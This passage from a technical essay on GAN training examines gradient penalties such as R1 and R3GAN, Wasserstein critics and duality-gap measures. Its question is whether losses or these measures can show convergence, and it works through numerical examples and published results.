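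Most GAN programs update the two networks in turn. In the Dirac-GAN, this changes the spiral into a cycle of roughly constant size if the steps aren't too large, and the loss still goes up and down. With the non-saturating loss and infinitely small steps, the Dirac-GAN converges to its equilibrium, but extremely slowly.

It isn't clear how much of this carries over to large networks. Circling the equilibrium without getting closer to it depends on the data lying on a thin surface, as photographs seem to. Earlier work had shown that GANs converge near the equilibrium if both distributions have densities that fill the space. But if the data only lie close to a thin surface, the eigenvalues lie close to the imaginary axis, and training may need impractically small steps. The GANs that Berard and colleagues examined did come to rest, however, and Mescheder and colleagues accept that stable solutions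 may exist for some networks without any special measures. Circling can therefore make the loss oscillate, but an oscillating loss alone doesn't show that the networks are circling.

### A penalty on the discriminator's slope

What the Dirac-GAN lacks is anything that flattens the discriminator once the generator is right. Mescheder and colleagues supplied this with the R1 penalty, which they subtract from the discriminator's objective:

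R1 = (γ/2) × the average of ‖∇D(x)‖² over real samples

∇D(x) is the slope of the discriminator's raw score at x, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. When the generated distribution matches the real one, a slope at the data adds the penalty to the discriminator's loss without otherwise reducing that loss. Training therefore flattens the discriminator's score there, and the generator no longer receives a gradient from it.

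In the game above, the penalty is γψ²/2 and the discriminator's update becomes ψ → ψ + 0.1(θ − γψ). The eigenvalues are now

−γ/2 ± √(γ²/4 − 1)

With γ = 1, the eigenvalues are −0.5 ± 0.87i. The players still rotate, but they spiral inwards because the real part is negative. From the same start and with the same step size, their distance from the equilibrium after 100 steps is about 0.008 instead of 1.64. At γ = 2, the rotation disappears and the game behaves like an ordinary minimisation.

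The researchers proved that R1, or a matching penalty on generated samples called R2, makes much more general GANs converge, even when the data lie on a thin surface. The guarantee is local, meaning that training has to begin close enough to an equilibrium. It also requires small enough steps, a generator that can reproduce the data exactly, and a discriminator that can detect any departure from the data. Adding random noise to the samples also gives local convergence in the Dirac-GAN. *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history of the field, still presents noise and penalties of this kind as the two ways to ensure local convergence.

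In practice the penalty seems to help. Mescheder and colleagues found that R1 and R2 did slightly better than training without a penalty on four two-dimensional data sets. The difference was larger for photographs. Training on all 1,000 classes of ImageNet and on large celebrity portraits was stable with R1 but quickly ended in mode collapse without a penalty.

### R3GAN

A local guarantee does not cover the start of training. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern Baseline GAN* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) tests how much this matters. Its model, R3GAN, combines both penalties with a relativistic loss, in which the discriminator scores each generated sample relative to a real one.

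The relativistic loss is meant to prevent mode collapse. With the ordinary loss, the discriminator may need only one boundary between real and generated samples, and the generator can then move all its samples just past that boundary, wherever they land. Pairing each generated sample with a real one keeps a boundary near every real sample. Earlier work had shown that this loss has no local minima in which the generator misses modes, but gradient descent may still fail to reach the minimum. Huang and colleagues proved that the relativistic GAN does not always converge without a penalty, and that it converges locally with the R1 or R2 penalty, under assumptions similar to those for ordinary GANs.

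They then trained small networks on images that combine handwritten digits in 1,000 equally common ways, so that a separate classifier could count how many of the combinations the generator produced.

| Loss | Penalties | Combinations produced | KL divergence from the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relativistic | R1 and R2 | 1,000 | 0.078 |
| Ordinary | R1 and R2 | 693 | 0.927 |
| Relativistic | R1 only | Training diverged | – |
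| Ordinary | R1 only | Training diverged | – |

R1 alone is enough for the proof, but training with it failed here, and varying γ from 0.1 to 100 did not help. This is probably because training starts far from any equilibrium, where a penalty on real images does little to control the discriminator's behaviour on generated ones. In the failed runs, the discriminator's slope on generated samples exploded. Earlier studies had traced such explosions to discriminators that memorised the real images, so memorisation can apparently make training fail as well as distort the loss. R1 alone had worked for Mescheder and colleagues on ImageNet, which suggests that the outcome also depends on the networks.

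R3GAN also produced good images. On photographs of faces, it reached a Fréchet Inception Distance (FID, where lower is better) of 2.75, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2, a well-known earlier GAN. Most of the improvement seems to come from the newer network design. In shorter test runs that began from a stripped-down StyleGAN2, changing the loss lowered the FID from 12.46 to 11.65, and then changing the networks lowered it to 7.05. Huang and colleagues argue that the stable loss let them change the networks so freely. They had not tested the model on high-resolution ImageNet or on large text-to-image tasks.

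Other researchers have since used the loss. *GAS* (2025) uses it to help diffusion models produce images in fewer steps. *When Does Adversarial Refinement Help?* (2026) reports a negative result from adapting R3GAN to fill gaps in time series.

### Does steadier training make the loss readable?

If the penalties stop the networks from circling, they remove one cause of swings in the loss, which should then settle when the networks are near an equilibrium. The loss curves can also show a serious breakdown, as when the generator's loss visibly diverged in the runs with R1 alone.

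But a settled loss is not evidence of a good generator. With both penalties, the ordinary GAN trained stably and produced only 693 of the 1,000 combinations. Fedus and colleagues had found that two other slope penalties made training on real images more stable but did not eliminate mode collapse.

The value at which the loss settles is no more informative than before. In the relativistic loss, the discriminator's error on a pair is ln(1 + e^−d), where d is the real sample's score minus the generated one's. A discriminator that gives everything the same score has d = 0 and a loss of ln 2, whatever the generator produces. The penalties also pull the discriminator away from D*, so V/2 + ln 2 falls below the JSD by an unknown amount that depends on γ. If a program logs the penalties together with the loss, they add a further amount to the logged value.

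Noise makes the loss more informative, but the loss then also depends on the amount of noise. Blurring the parallel lines makes them overlap, so the JSD shrinks gradually as the lines approach each other. With the same generator and the lines a distance of 1 apart, noise with a standard deviation of 1 gives a JSD of about 0.11, while noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives almost exactly ln 2. Arjovsky and Bottou rejected the noisy JSD as a measure of quality for this reason.

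The generator's loss can be partly interpretable if one of its terms doesn't depend on the discriminator. In *When Does Adversarial Refinement Help?*, the loss includes the error between the filled-in values and the true ones, and that term means the same thing at every step because the true values don't change. Most image generators have no such target, because no particular photograph is the correct output for a given set of random numbers.

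Mescheder and colleagues wrote that for high-dimensional problems "we lack a metric that can reliably detect non-convergent behavior". They therefore first checked their theory on two-dimensional data, where they could estimate the distance between the generated and real distributions directly instead of using the loss.

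## Did the Wasserstein loss produce a curve that can be read?

Arjovsky and colleagues designed the Wasserstein GAN (WGAN) so that its loss would fall gradually as the generated distribution approached the real one. In their experiments, the loss fell as the images improved, which makes the WGAN the main counterexample to the idea that an adversary's loss never shows progress. The results of later tests were more mixed, partly because the loss estimated the Wasserstein distance poorly.

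### The earth-mover distance

The Wasserstein distance is also called the earth-mover distance. Think of the generated distribution as a heap of earth that has to be moved into the shape of the real one. A transport plan specifies how much earth goes from each place to each other place. Its cost is the amount moved times the distance, and the Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest plan:

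W(p, q) = the minimum, over all transport plans, of E[‖x − y‖]

Here y is the point where a piece of earth starts and x is the point where it ends up.

Suppose half the real data lie at 0 and half at 10. A generator that produces only 0 has to move half its probability a distance of 10, so W is 5. If it learns to produce 0 and 9 equally often, W falls to 0.5, and with 0 and 9.9 it falls to 0.05. The JSD is 0.347 for both improved generators, because neither 9 nor 9.9 exactly matches 10.

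Finding the cheapest plan for a whole distribution of photographs is impractical, but W also has a dual form, which a neural network can approximate:

W(p, q) = the maximum, over all 1-Lipschitz functions f, of E[f(x)] − E[f(G(z))]

A function is 1-Lipschitz if its values at two points never differ by more than the distance between them. Moving earth from y to x therefore changes f by at most the distance travelled, so the difference between f's averages on the real and generated data can't exceed the smallest average distance over which any plan moves the earth. By the Kantorovich-Rubinstein theorem, the best f reaches this limit. In the example, f(x) = x averages 5 on the real data and 0 for the generator that produces only 0, so the difference is again 5.

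### Training the critic

In a WGAN, a neural network takes the place of f. It is called a critic because its score can be any number rather than a probability. Each training round begins with five critic steps. In each step, the program draws 64 real and 64 generated images and adjusts the critic's weights to widen the gap between its average scores on the two batches. It then clips the weights, resetting any below −0.01 or above 0.01 to the nearer limit. After the five critic steps, the generator takes one step to raise the critic's average score on generated images.

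The gap just before the generator's step is the estimate of W. The critic's loss is the same number with a minus sign, but papers usually plot the gap, so a lower curve is better.

Clipping keeps the critic's slope below some limit K, because a network with small weights can't change its output quickly. The largest possible gap is then K times W. Arjovsky and colleagues called clipping "a clearly terrible way" to limit the slope, but kept it because it was simple and already worked well.

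The slope limit also stops the critic from forming two flat regions with a steep jump between them, so a nearly optimal critic can still guide the generator, which a nearly optimal standard discriminator often can't do. Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017) proved in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* that, under mild conditions, the best critic has a slope of exactly 1 along the line from each generated point to the real point paired with it by the optimal transport plan. Training the critic for longer should therefore improve both the generator's gradient and the estimate of W.

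### The bedroom curves

Arjovsky and colleagues plotted the gap for the same bedroom photographs on which the JSD estimate had failed. The gap fell as the images improved, quickly with a convolutional generator and steadily with a fully connected one. Both runs used the same critic design, so their values were comparable.

In the third run, both networks were fully connected and the learning rates were high, so training failed. The gap stayed flat and the images didn't change. The gap therefore matched image quality even in a failed run, whereas the standard GAN's estimate had gone up and down regardless of image quality. Training was also sometimes unstable with a high learning rate or an optimiser that used momentum, and in the momentum runs the loss blew up as the samples got worse.

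As with the JSD curves, the researchers judged the images by eye and showed one smoothed curve per pair. But they also reported using the loss to check their experiments "repeatedly and without failure", which suggests it was useful well beyond the three published runs.

"Wasserstein GAN" does not propose the loss as a general measure of quality. The loss estimates the Wasserstein distance multiplied by an unknown factor K, which depends on the critic's design, so values from different critics aren't comparable. For example, in a ReLU critic with four layers of weights and no bias terms, doubling the clipping limit multiplies the largest possible gap between average scores on real and generated samples by 2⁴, or 16, with the same generator. The critic's limited capacity also makes it hard to know how close the estimate is to the true distance.

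### A critic that memorises digits

Gulrajani and colleagues found that clipping pushed most weights to the two ends of the allowed range and left the critic with very simple functions. They replaced it with a gradient penalty, which they added to the critic's loss:

10 × the average of (‖∇D(x)‖ − 1)²

This penalty is averaged over random points on straight lines between real and generated samples. It pulls the discriminator's slope towards 1, whereas the R1 penalty pulls it towards 0. On bedroom photographs, the gap still fell and levelled off as the generator trained.

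Gulrajani and colleagues then trained large networks on only 1,000 handwritten digits and computed the gap on both those digits and digits kept out of training. The two curves moved apart, both with clipping and with the penalty. With the penalty, the gap slowly rose on the training digits while it fell on the held-out digits. They concluded that the critic was overfitting and that "all bets are off" about whether the loss still tracked sample quality.

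The falling held-out curve doesn't necessarily show that the generator is improving either. A critic that has memorised its training digits may give new digits similar scores to generated ones, which makes the held-out gap small however bad the generator is. The distance between the training and held-out curves is a sign that neither is reliable.

### Did the distance improve the images?

WGANs' success at making images seemed to support the idea that their loss measured the right thing. Gulrajani and colleagues trained 200 randomly chosen network designs with both the standard loss and the penalised WGAN loss, using recommended settings for each. A run counted as successful if it reached an Inception score of 5, a measure of image quality based on a separate classifier. Of the 200 designs, 42 succeeded with both losses, 147 with only the WGAN loss, and none with only the standard loss.

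Such an advantage may come largely from the settings. In *Are GANs Created Equal?*, Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) compared seven GAN losses using essentially the same networks. They tried 100 combinations of settings for each loss on each data set, then retrained the best version of each 50 times. The table gives the average FID (lower is better) for three of the losses.

| Loss | Handwritten digits | Clothing | CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | Celebrity faces |
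|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-saturating | 6.8 | 26.5 | 58.5 | 55.0 |
| WGAN with clipping | 6.7 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 41.3 |
| WGAN with gradient penalty | 20.3 | 24.5 | 55.8 | 30.0 |

Lucic and colleagues concluded that most models can reach similar scores with enough tuning and restarts, and that no loss consistently beat the non-saturating one. This seems a little strong for the clipped WGAN, which had a better average than the non-saturating GAN on all four data sets, although the difference on digits was negligible. On faces, a large difference remained after tuning. But the penalised WGAN was the best of the three on faces and by far the worst on digits, so the choice of loss alone doesn't determine how well a model scores.

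This study compared images, not loss curves. It chose the best point in each run by FID, so it leaves open whether the WGAN loss could have been used to choose that point. It does weaken the inference that good images mean the distance was estimated well.

### The loss and the true distance

Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues (2021) checked the estimate directly in *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)*. They computed the exact distance between two fixed sets of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, which was 41.21. Then they trained a critic with the gradient penalty for 300,000 steps and divided its gap by its steepest measured slope to correct for the unknown K. The result was about a tenth of the true distance. A critic in ordinary training usually gets at most ten steps before the generator changes, which makes its task harder.

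This test may be harsher than it looks. Both sets contained real photographs, and if they were random draws from the same collection, most of the distance between them came from the limited number of images. A critic would have had to memorise individual images to find it. Dividing by the steepest slope also lets a single steep spot shrink the estimate. But the corrected loss was also too low when the researchers trained a WGAN on eight clusters in the plane, where 1,000 samples are enough to measure the distance well. The true distance at the end was 6.92 times the corrected loss.

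A constant error of this kind would leave the curve readable, since an estimate that is always seven times too small still falls when the true distance falls. A more damaging result came from training on celebrity faces, where the penalised WGAN's loss didn't decrease even though the samples kept getting better. Stanczuk and colleagues gave the same explanation as for a standard GAN, that the loss reflects how well the generator is doing relative to the current critic.

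### Why better estimates gave worse images

A more accurate estimate might seem to be the solution. Mallasto, Montúfar and Gerolin (2019), in *How Well Do WGANs Estimate the Wasserstein Metric?*, tested a method called the c-transform, which doesn't need to limit the critic's slope. For each generated image y, it replaces the critic's score with

the minimum, over real images x in the batch, of ‖x − y‖ − f(x)

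and adds the average of these values to the critic's average score on the real images. This gave better estimates of the distance between batches than clipping or the gradient penalty, but it didn't give the best images. Stanczuk and colleagues repeated the experiment with larger images and stronger networks. The c-transform matched the batch distance very closely and produced blurry faces, while the gradient penalty matched it badly and produced realistic ones.

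The distance between two small batches is a bad training target, even if a critic estimates it accurately. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Training Wasserstein GANs without gradient penalties*, proved that in the simplest case, where the data are single numbers and each batch contains one sample, the average distance is smallest if the generator always produces the median. For example, if the real data are equally often 0, 1 and 10, a generator that always produces 1 has an average distance of (1 + 0 + 9)/3 = 3.33 from a random real sample. A perfect generator has an average distance of 4.44, because it also produces 0 and 10, which are farther from the real data on average.

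Similarly, Stanczuk and colleagues found that a batch made up only of copies of the average face was closer to a typical real batch than another real batch was. Larger batches reduce the error very slowly, in proportion to n^(−1/d), where n is the number of samples and d is the number of dimensions. In 20 dimensions, roughly the estimated intrinsic dimension of common image collections, halving the error takes about a million times as many samples. The pixel-by-pixel distance between individual images is also a problem, because two photographs of the same person in different light can be far apart.

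A critic can be accurate without spoiling the images, though. Kwon and colleagues used the c-transform only to correct the critic when it broke the slope limit, and trained the generator on the ordinary gap in critic scores. Their method's estimate matched the true distance between images of the digits 1 and 2, and its generated images looked about as good as those of the penalised WGAN. They checked the distance on fixed sets of digit images and on points in the plane, which are much simpler than photographs of faces.

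A WGAN can also train well while its critic's loss curve is misleading, because the generator uses only the critic's slope. Korotin, Kolesov and Burnaev (2022), in *Kantorovich Strikes Back! Wasserstein GANs are not Optimal Transport?*, tested this by building pairs of distributions for which they knew both the exact distance and the best critic. They started with a known 1-Lipschitz function and moved the points of one distribution along lines on which that function had a slope of 1, which provably minimizes the average distance moved. None of the WGAN methods they tested computed the distance accurately in high dimensions, but many gave a reasonable approximation of the slope.

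### Training a new critic for each generator

The most encouraging evidence comes from a loss computed separately from training. In *Approximability of Discriminators Implies Diversity in GANs*, Bai, Ma and Risteski (2019) froze the generator at intervals, trained a new critic with limited weights against it from scratch, and recorded the gap between the critic's average scores for real and generated samples. That gap tracked the generator's quality. Arjovsky and Bottou had done much the same with a standard discriminator and found a loss near zero every time.

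In one experiment, the generator was an invertible network with ten inputs and ten outputs, so the researchers could compute the KL divergence between the real and generated distributions. They trained it from six random starting points. The KL divergence began at about 10 to 30 and fell below 1 in the best run. The newly trained critics' gap followed the KL divergence closely, both within and between runs, and much more closely than the training loss did. On curves in the plane, where the KL divergence doesn't exist, the gap followed the Wasserstein distance instead.

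Bai and colleagues also compared pairs of generators that differed only by random changes to their weights, to rule out effects of training. The correlation between the gap and the KL divergence, both on a logarithmic scale, was 0.73 with a specially designed critic and 0.75 with an ordinary one. But when the generators were trained normally, the ordinary critic's gap was less consistent between runs.

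The special critic works because it can represent ln(p/q) for every pair of distributions p and q that the generator can produce. The gap for that function is the average of ln(p/q) over real samples minus its average over generated ones, which equals KL(p‖q) + KL(q‖p). The best critic's gap is at least this large, so a small gap rules out a large divergence. Because the critic only has to tell apart distributions that its generator can produce, it can be large enough to detect missing modes without being large enough to memorise the data.

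### When a critic's loss shows progress

If a critic's slope is at most K, the gap between its average scores on held-out real and generated samples can't exceed K times the Wasserstein distance W, apart from sampling error. A large gap is therefore good evidence that the generator is still far from the data. A small gap is informative only if the critic is close to its optimum, since it may otherwise reflect a weak critic.

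The number of training steps doesn't establish that a critic has reached its optimum, as the 300,000-step test showed. A better check is to train several new critics from different random starts against the same frozen generator until their gaps on held-out data stop growing, and to keep the largest gap. Bai and colleagues used five random starts for their pairs of generators. If the gaps differ widely between starts, the critics probably haven't reached their optimum.

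Comparing saved generators in this way requires the same critic architecture and the same clipping limit or penalty each time, since changing any of them can change K. Even then, a gradient penalty only discourages steep slopes, so K may drift from one critic to the next, and the slope is worth measuring too. Removing the limit altogether would bring back the discriminator that separates every generator's samples from real data perfectly.

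An ordinary WGAN curve usually comes from a critic with a fixed architecture and some limit on its slope, but the critic has had only a few steps to catch up with the generator, and the program computes the gap on training data. That was apparently enough for the bedroom photographs but not for the faces. Training new critics is slower, and Bai and colleagues tested it only on synthetic data with at most ten dimensions. For photographs, it is still unclear whether a critic can be strong enough to detect what a generator has left out without being strong enough to memorise the training images.

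## Can one measure how far the two networks are from equilibrium?

Training a new critic against a frozen generator tests only the generator. A measure from game theory, the duality gap, tests both players. It is the sum of what each could gain by changing its strategy while the other stays the same, and it is zero exactly at an equilibrium. Grnarova, Levy and colleagues (2018), in *A Domain Agnostic Measure for Monitoring and Evaluating GANs*, proposed plotting the gap in place of the losses. Computing the gap requires neither labels nor a network trained on photographs, so it can be used for any kind of data.

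Let M(u, v) be the payoff of a game in which a generator with parameters u tries to lower M and a discriminator with parameters v tries to raise it. In a standard GAN, M is V. The duality gap of the pair is

DG(u, v) = max over v′ of M(u, v′) − min over u′ of M(u′, v)

The first term is the highest payoff any discriminator could achieve against the current generator, and the second is the lowest payoff any generator could achieve against the current discriminator. Each player could also stay as it is, so the first term is at least M(u, v), the second is at most M(u, v), and the gap between them can't be negative.

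Suppose the generator θ and the discriminator ψ in the earlier game with payoff θψ are both limited to the range from −1 to 1. The best discriminator against θ is the end of the range with the same sign as θ, which gives a payoff of |θ|. The best generator against ψ gives a payoff of −|ψ|. The gap is therefore |θ| + |ψ|.

At (0.6, 0) the payoff is 0, the same as at equilibrium, but the gap is 0.6 because the discriminator could raise the payoff to 0.6 by moving to 1. At (0, 0.6) the generator is perfect, but the gap is again 0.6 because a generator could exploit the discriminator's slope to lower the payoff by 0.6. A large gap can therefore come from a bad discriminator paired with a good generator.

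The bounds on θ and ψ are necessary because without them the discriminator could gain without limit whenever θ is not 0, and the gap would be infinite almost everywhere.

### Why a small gap rules out a large divergence

Grnarova and colleagues proved that the gap is at least as large as the JSD if both networks have unlimited capacity. The best discriminator against the current generator is D*, so the first term is 2 JSD − 2 ln 2. For the second term, consider a generator that copies the data exactly. Against this generator, V is the average of ln D(x) + ln(1 − D(x)) over real samples, which can't exceed −2 ln 2 because D(1 − D) is largest at D = 1/2. The best generator pushes V at least as low as the copy does, so the second term is at most −2 ln 2. Subtracting the second term from the first gives

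DG ≥ 2 JSD

The paper halves V in this proof, which removes the factor of 2. The table applies the formula to the earlier data set of 80% A and 20% B samples. It lists half the gap so the values can be compared directly with the JSD.

| Generator's q (A, B) | Discriminator's output on A, B | V | Half the gap | True JSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.2 | 0.5, 0.5 | −1.386 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | −1.386 | 0.051 | 0.051 |
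| 0, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | −1.386 | 0.423 | 0.423 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.615, 0.286 | −1.285 | 0.155 | 0.051 |
| 0.8, 0.2 | 0.615, 0.286 | −1.471 | 0.104 | 0 |

V is the same for the first three generators, but the gap differs among them and matches the JSD exactly. The gap is larger than the JSD in the last two rows, where a generator could exploit the discriminator by producing only A.

The proof assumes a discriminator with unlimited capacity. If the discriminator can only give the same output for every input, as in the earlier example, it settles on 1/2 and the gap is zero whatever the generator produces. A real discriminator too small to detect what data is missing from the generator's output has the same problem to a lesser degree.

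### Estimating the gap

Finding the exact gap is not feasible because it requires finding the best possible network twice. Grnarova and colleagues instead search for good opponents by ordinary training. They split the data into three separate parts and train the GAN on the first.

To measure the gap at some point in training, they copy the current discriminator and train the copy on the second part of the data for a fixed number of steps, with the generator frozen. They also copy the generator and train that copy against the frozen discriminator. Then they compute both payoffs on the third part and take the difference. This last step needs new data because the discriminator's copy may have memorised the second part.

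Starting each copy from the current parameters saves time. It also usually keeps the estimate from being negative, since each copy starts at the current payoff and improves on it. The generator's copy may collapse to a single mode during the search, but this does not harm the estimate, which uses only the copy's payoff.

The estimate depends on how long the search lasts. In the θψ game, k gradient steps of size s move the discriminator's copy by ksθ and the generator's copy by −ksψ, so the estimated gap is

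ks(θ² + ψ²)

With ten search steps of 0.1, the estimated gap equals the squared distance from the equilibrium. For the players that spiralled outwards in the earlier table, it would be 1.00 at the start, 1.17 at step 16, 1.37 at step 32 and 2.70 at step 100. The payoff was close to zero at both step 16 and step 32, so the estimated gap is a much better guide to the distance here. But doubling the number of search steps would double every estimate.

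Real networks are less sensitive than this to the number of search steps. Grnarova and colleagues trained five GANs on a ring of eight clusters and estimated each gap with searches of 500 to 2,000 steps. For a GAN that had found only one cluster, the estimate rose from 10.0 to 12.3. For the best GAN, it fell from 0.008 to 0.001. The ranking of the five GANs never changed, and they recommend using the same number of steps for every model in a comparison.

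If each search finds an opponent within ε of the best one, the true gap exceeds the estimate by at most 2ε, but nobody knows ε for a large network.

For photographs, the exact gap might not be useful anyway. If real and generated images lie on thin surfaces that hardly meet, the JSD is ln 2 for every generator, and the gap between unlimited networks is at least 2 ln 2, or 1.386. The best GANs that Grnarova and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 had estimated gaps of about 0.2. The estimates can be that low only because a short search with an ordinary network doesn't find the perfect discriminator. They probably show how much an opponent can improve in a limited time, which is more useful for comparing generators than a number that is the same for all of them.

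### What the estimate detected

On clusters in the plane, the estimate separated good runs from bad ones. A GAN that covered all eight clusters of a ring ended with a gap of 0.04, and an unstable one that covered two ended with a gap of 13. On a grid of 25 clusters, the gap was 0.03 for a GAN that covered them all and 12.09 for one that covered three.

Grnarova and colleagues then used data clustered on a flat sheet in three-dimensional space, a simple example of the thin surfaces on which photographs seem to lie. Without regularisation, the GAN's gap fell and stayed low until about 40,000 steps, then rose as the generator collapsed. An engineer could have used that curve to choose a copy of the generator saved before the collapse. With regularisation, the gap stayed close to zero.

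Mode collapse is harder to see when training is stable. The researchers trained a GAN on the MNIST handwritten digits until its generator produced only one digit and stopped changing. The gap was flat but well above zero, so the failure was visible only in the gap's level and not in its trend.

The gap can also be useful where image-quality scores are not. Cosmologists run slow simulations of how matter spreads through the universe, and Grnarova and colleagues trained a WGAN to imitate slices of them. They compared the generated slices with the simulated ones on three statistics cosmologists use, and checked how closely each general measure followed the errors in those statistics. The one-sided loss in the table is the first term of the gap.

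| Measure | Correlation with error in mass histogram | In peak histogram | In power spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duality gap | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| One-sided loss | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| FID | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.34 |

FID did worst, probably because it relies on a network trained on ordinary photographs. But even the gap's correlations are moderate, and a cosmologist who can compute the three statistics has little reason to use the gap instead.

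### Testing only the generator

The one-sided loss, which Grnarova and colleagues call the minimax loss, is the payoff against the strongest discriminator found, max over v′ of M(u, v′). It leaves out the search for a better generator and needs only samples, so it also works for generators that were not trained as part of a GAN. It reaches its lowest possible value, −1.386, when the best discriminator does no better than guessing.

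The researchers compared the full gap, the one-sided loss and FID for four GANs trained on CIFAR-10. Two of the GANs used spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer's output can change for a given change in its input. The last two columns give correlations with FID for each type of GAN.

| GAN | FID | Duality gap | One-sided loss | Correlation of gap with FID | Correlation of one-sided loss with FID |
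|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-saturating | 28.65 | 2.36 | −1.07 | 0.32 | 0.88 |
| With spectral normalisation | 22.25 | 0.21 | −1.31 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| With spectral normalisation and gradient penalty | 23.46 | 0.23 | −1.30 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| WGAN with gradient penalty | 72.23 | 4.53 | −0.20 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

All three measures ranked the GANs in the same order. This is modest evidence, since there were only four GANs and two were nearly tied. The gap took 27 seconds to compute, the one-sided loss took 7 seconds, and FID took 120 seconds.

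Grnarova and colleagues suspected that the correlation was only 0.32 because, without regularisation, the discriminator might be getting worse while the generator improved. The numbers in the table fit this. The plain GAN's one-sided loss is only 0.32 above its minimum of −1.386, so about 2.04 of its gap of 2.36 comes from weaknesses in the discriminator. Someone who only wants good images should therefore probably prefer the one-sided loss, which was also the better guide to the cosmology statistics.

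Arjovsky and Bottou had measured almost the same thing when they trained new discriminators against frozen generators, and their discriminators became nearly perfect every time. Grnarova and colleagues' discriminators did little better than guessing against the two best generators. Grnarova and colleagues trained for only 150 steps, but this can't fully explain the difference, because Arjovsky and Bottou's discriminators sometimes became nearly perfect in fewer than 50. Spectral normalisation and the use of new images for the final measurement probably also contributed.

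However, measuring on new images can give a loss below the best discriminator's minimum. In another test, Grnarova and colleagues used real images as the "generated" set but left out some of the classes. The one-sided loss was −1.69 with two classes, −2.53 with four and −3.14 with six. All three are below −1.386, the lowest the best discriminator can score, since it could always output 1/2. The trained discriminators had therefore presumably overfitted and made confident errors on new images. The loss still ranked the three cases correctly, but converting it to a divergence would have given a negative number.

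### When the search does not move

The estimate can be too low because the copies never leave their starting point. Gradient descent stops wherever the slope is zero, which includes many points that are not equilibria. If a GAN has settled at one of them, both copies start and stay there, and the estimated gap is zero.

Sidheekh and colleagues demonstrated this with a game in which one player chooses a number x to raise a payoff and the other chooses a number y to lower it. At the point (0, 0), the payoff has zero slope in both x and y, but it is at a minimum in x, so the first player could gain by moving either way. The ordinary estimate of the gap there was 0.00, even though the point is not an equilibrium.

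Their remedy is to add a little random noise to each copy's parameters before training it. At a true equilibrium, a slightly displaced copy returns to roughly the same payoff. At other resting points, the noise almost always moves the copy to where the gradient is nonzero and training can proceed. In the toy game, the estimate at (0, 0) rose to 49.2, while at a nearby equilibrium it rose only from 0.001 to 0.002.

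The repaired estimate was still far too low. With y fixed at 0, the payoff is

e^(−0.01x²) (0.09x⁴ + x²)

which reaches about 515 when x is near 14. Since y can't push the payoff below 0 when x is 0, the true gap is also about 515. The noise got the search moving, but the search found only about a tenth of the possible gain. The estimate was good enough to show that (0, 0) is not an equilibrium, though not to say how far from equilibrium it is.

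The noise also helped with real GANs. When GANs trained on two-dimensional clusters collapsed or diverged, the ordinary estimate generally settled near zero, while the perturbed one stayed positive. On MNIST, the ordinary estimate failed to detect both divergence and a stable mode collapse. Grnarova and colleagues had detected a stable collapse on MNIST using the ordinary estimate and the same 400 search steps, so whether the search stalls seems to depend on the networks and on how completely they have settled.

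However, some trained GANs are not at a point where a search would stall. When Farnia and Ozdaglar froze the discriminators and trained only the generators, the generators' losses fell without any added noise.

Too much noise raises the estimate even for a GAN that has converged. Sidheekh and colleagues found that noise about as large as the typical spread of a network's weights worked well. They used this version of the gap to choose learning rates and network sizes. They also trained a small controller network to decide whether to update the generator or the discriminator next, with a higher reward for a smaller gap. After training on a ring of clusters, the controller made WGANs converge faster on a grid of clusters and on MNIST than the usual schedule of five discriminator steps per generator step.

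### Good generators without an equilibrium

Some GANs produce good images without being at an equilibrium, and some have no equilibrium to reach. For these GANs, a better search estimates the gap more accurately, but that estimate could be large even for the best generator.

Farnia and Ozdaglar's example of data more spread out than the generator's samples can be shows how large the gap can get. Suppose the real data are normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 2. The generator can shift its samples anywhere but can't give them a standard deviation above 1, and the discriminator is a WGAN critic. The best generator produces samples centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and their Wasserstein distance from the data is 0.80. The best critic against it is |x|, which averages 1.60 on real samples and 0.80 on generated ones.

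If that critic is held fixed and the generator moves all its samples to around 5, the critic's average for them rises to 5.00 and the payoff falls from 0.80 to −3.40. By that measure the generator has improved, although its distance from the data has grown from 0.80 to about 5. The generator could lower the payoff without limit by moving its samples further out, so the best generator and its best critic have an infinite duality gap.

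No other pair in this game has a gap of zero either, because the smallest possible gap is 0.80. The first term of the gap is never below 0.80, and the second is never above 0, since a generator can always put all its samples where the critic's score is highest, or nearly so. The gap is exactly 0.80 when the best generator is paired with a critic that gives every point the same score, but a generator can learn nothing from such a critic.

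An equilibrium can exist even when the generator can't match the data. Farnia and Ozdaglar showed that a WGAN has one at its best generator if the data are narrower than anything the generator can produce.

### The proximal duality gap

The fixed critic is what makes the example go wrong. In real training, the critic would respond as soon as the generator started moving outwards. Farnia and Ozdaglar therefore replaced the payoff with one that lets the discriminator respond a little:

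V^λ(G, D) = max over D̃ of [V(G, D̃) − λ‖D̃ − D‖²]

D̃ is the discriminator after it has responded to the generator, and the last term penalizes its distance from D. This distance depends on how much the slopes of D̃ and D differ at real samples. A large λ keeps D̃ close to D, which brings back the original game. With λ = 0, the discriminator can respond fully to the generator. An equilibrium of the new game is called a proximal equilibrium.

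The researchers proved that the best generator in a WGAN is part of a proximal equilibrium under certain conditions. They also repeated their experiment with trained GANs, this time with λ = 0.1 and 50 discriminator steps per generator step. The payoff changed much less than before, and the images kept their quality.

Sidheekh, Aimen and Krishnan (2021), in *On Characterizing GAN Convergence Through Proximal Duality Gap*, turned this idea into a measure:

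DG^λ = max over D′ of V(G, D′) − min over G′ of V^λ(G′, D)

Only the second term has changed, so that the discriminator can now partly adapt to a generator that tries to exploit it. They proved that the proximal gap is at least the divergence between the generated and real data minus κ, where κ is the smallest divergence that any generator of the given design can reach. A proximal gap of zero therefore means that the generator is as good as its design allows, even if it can't match the data. In the example, κ is 0.80, and with λ = 0 the best generator has a proximal gap of 0.80 − 0.80 = 0.

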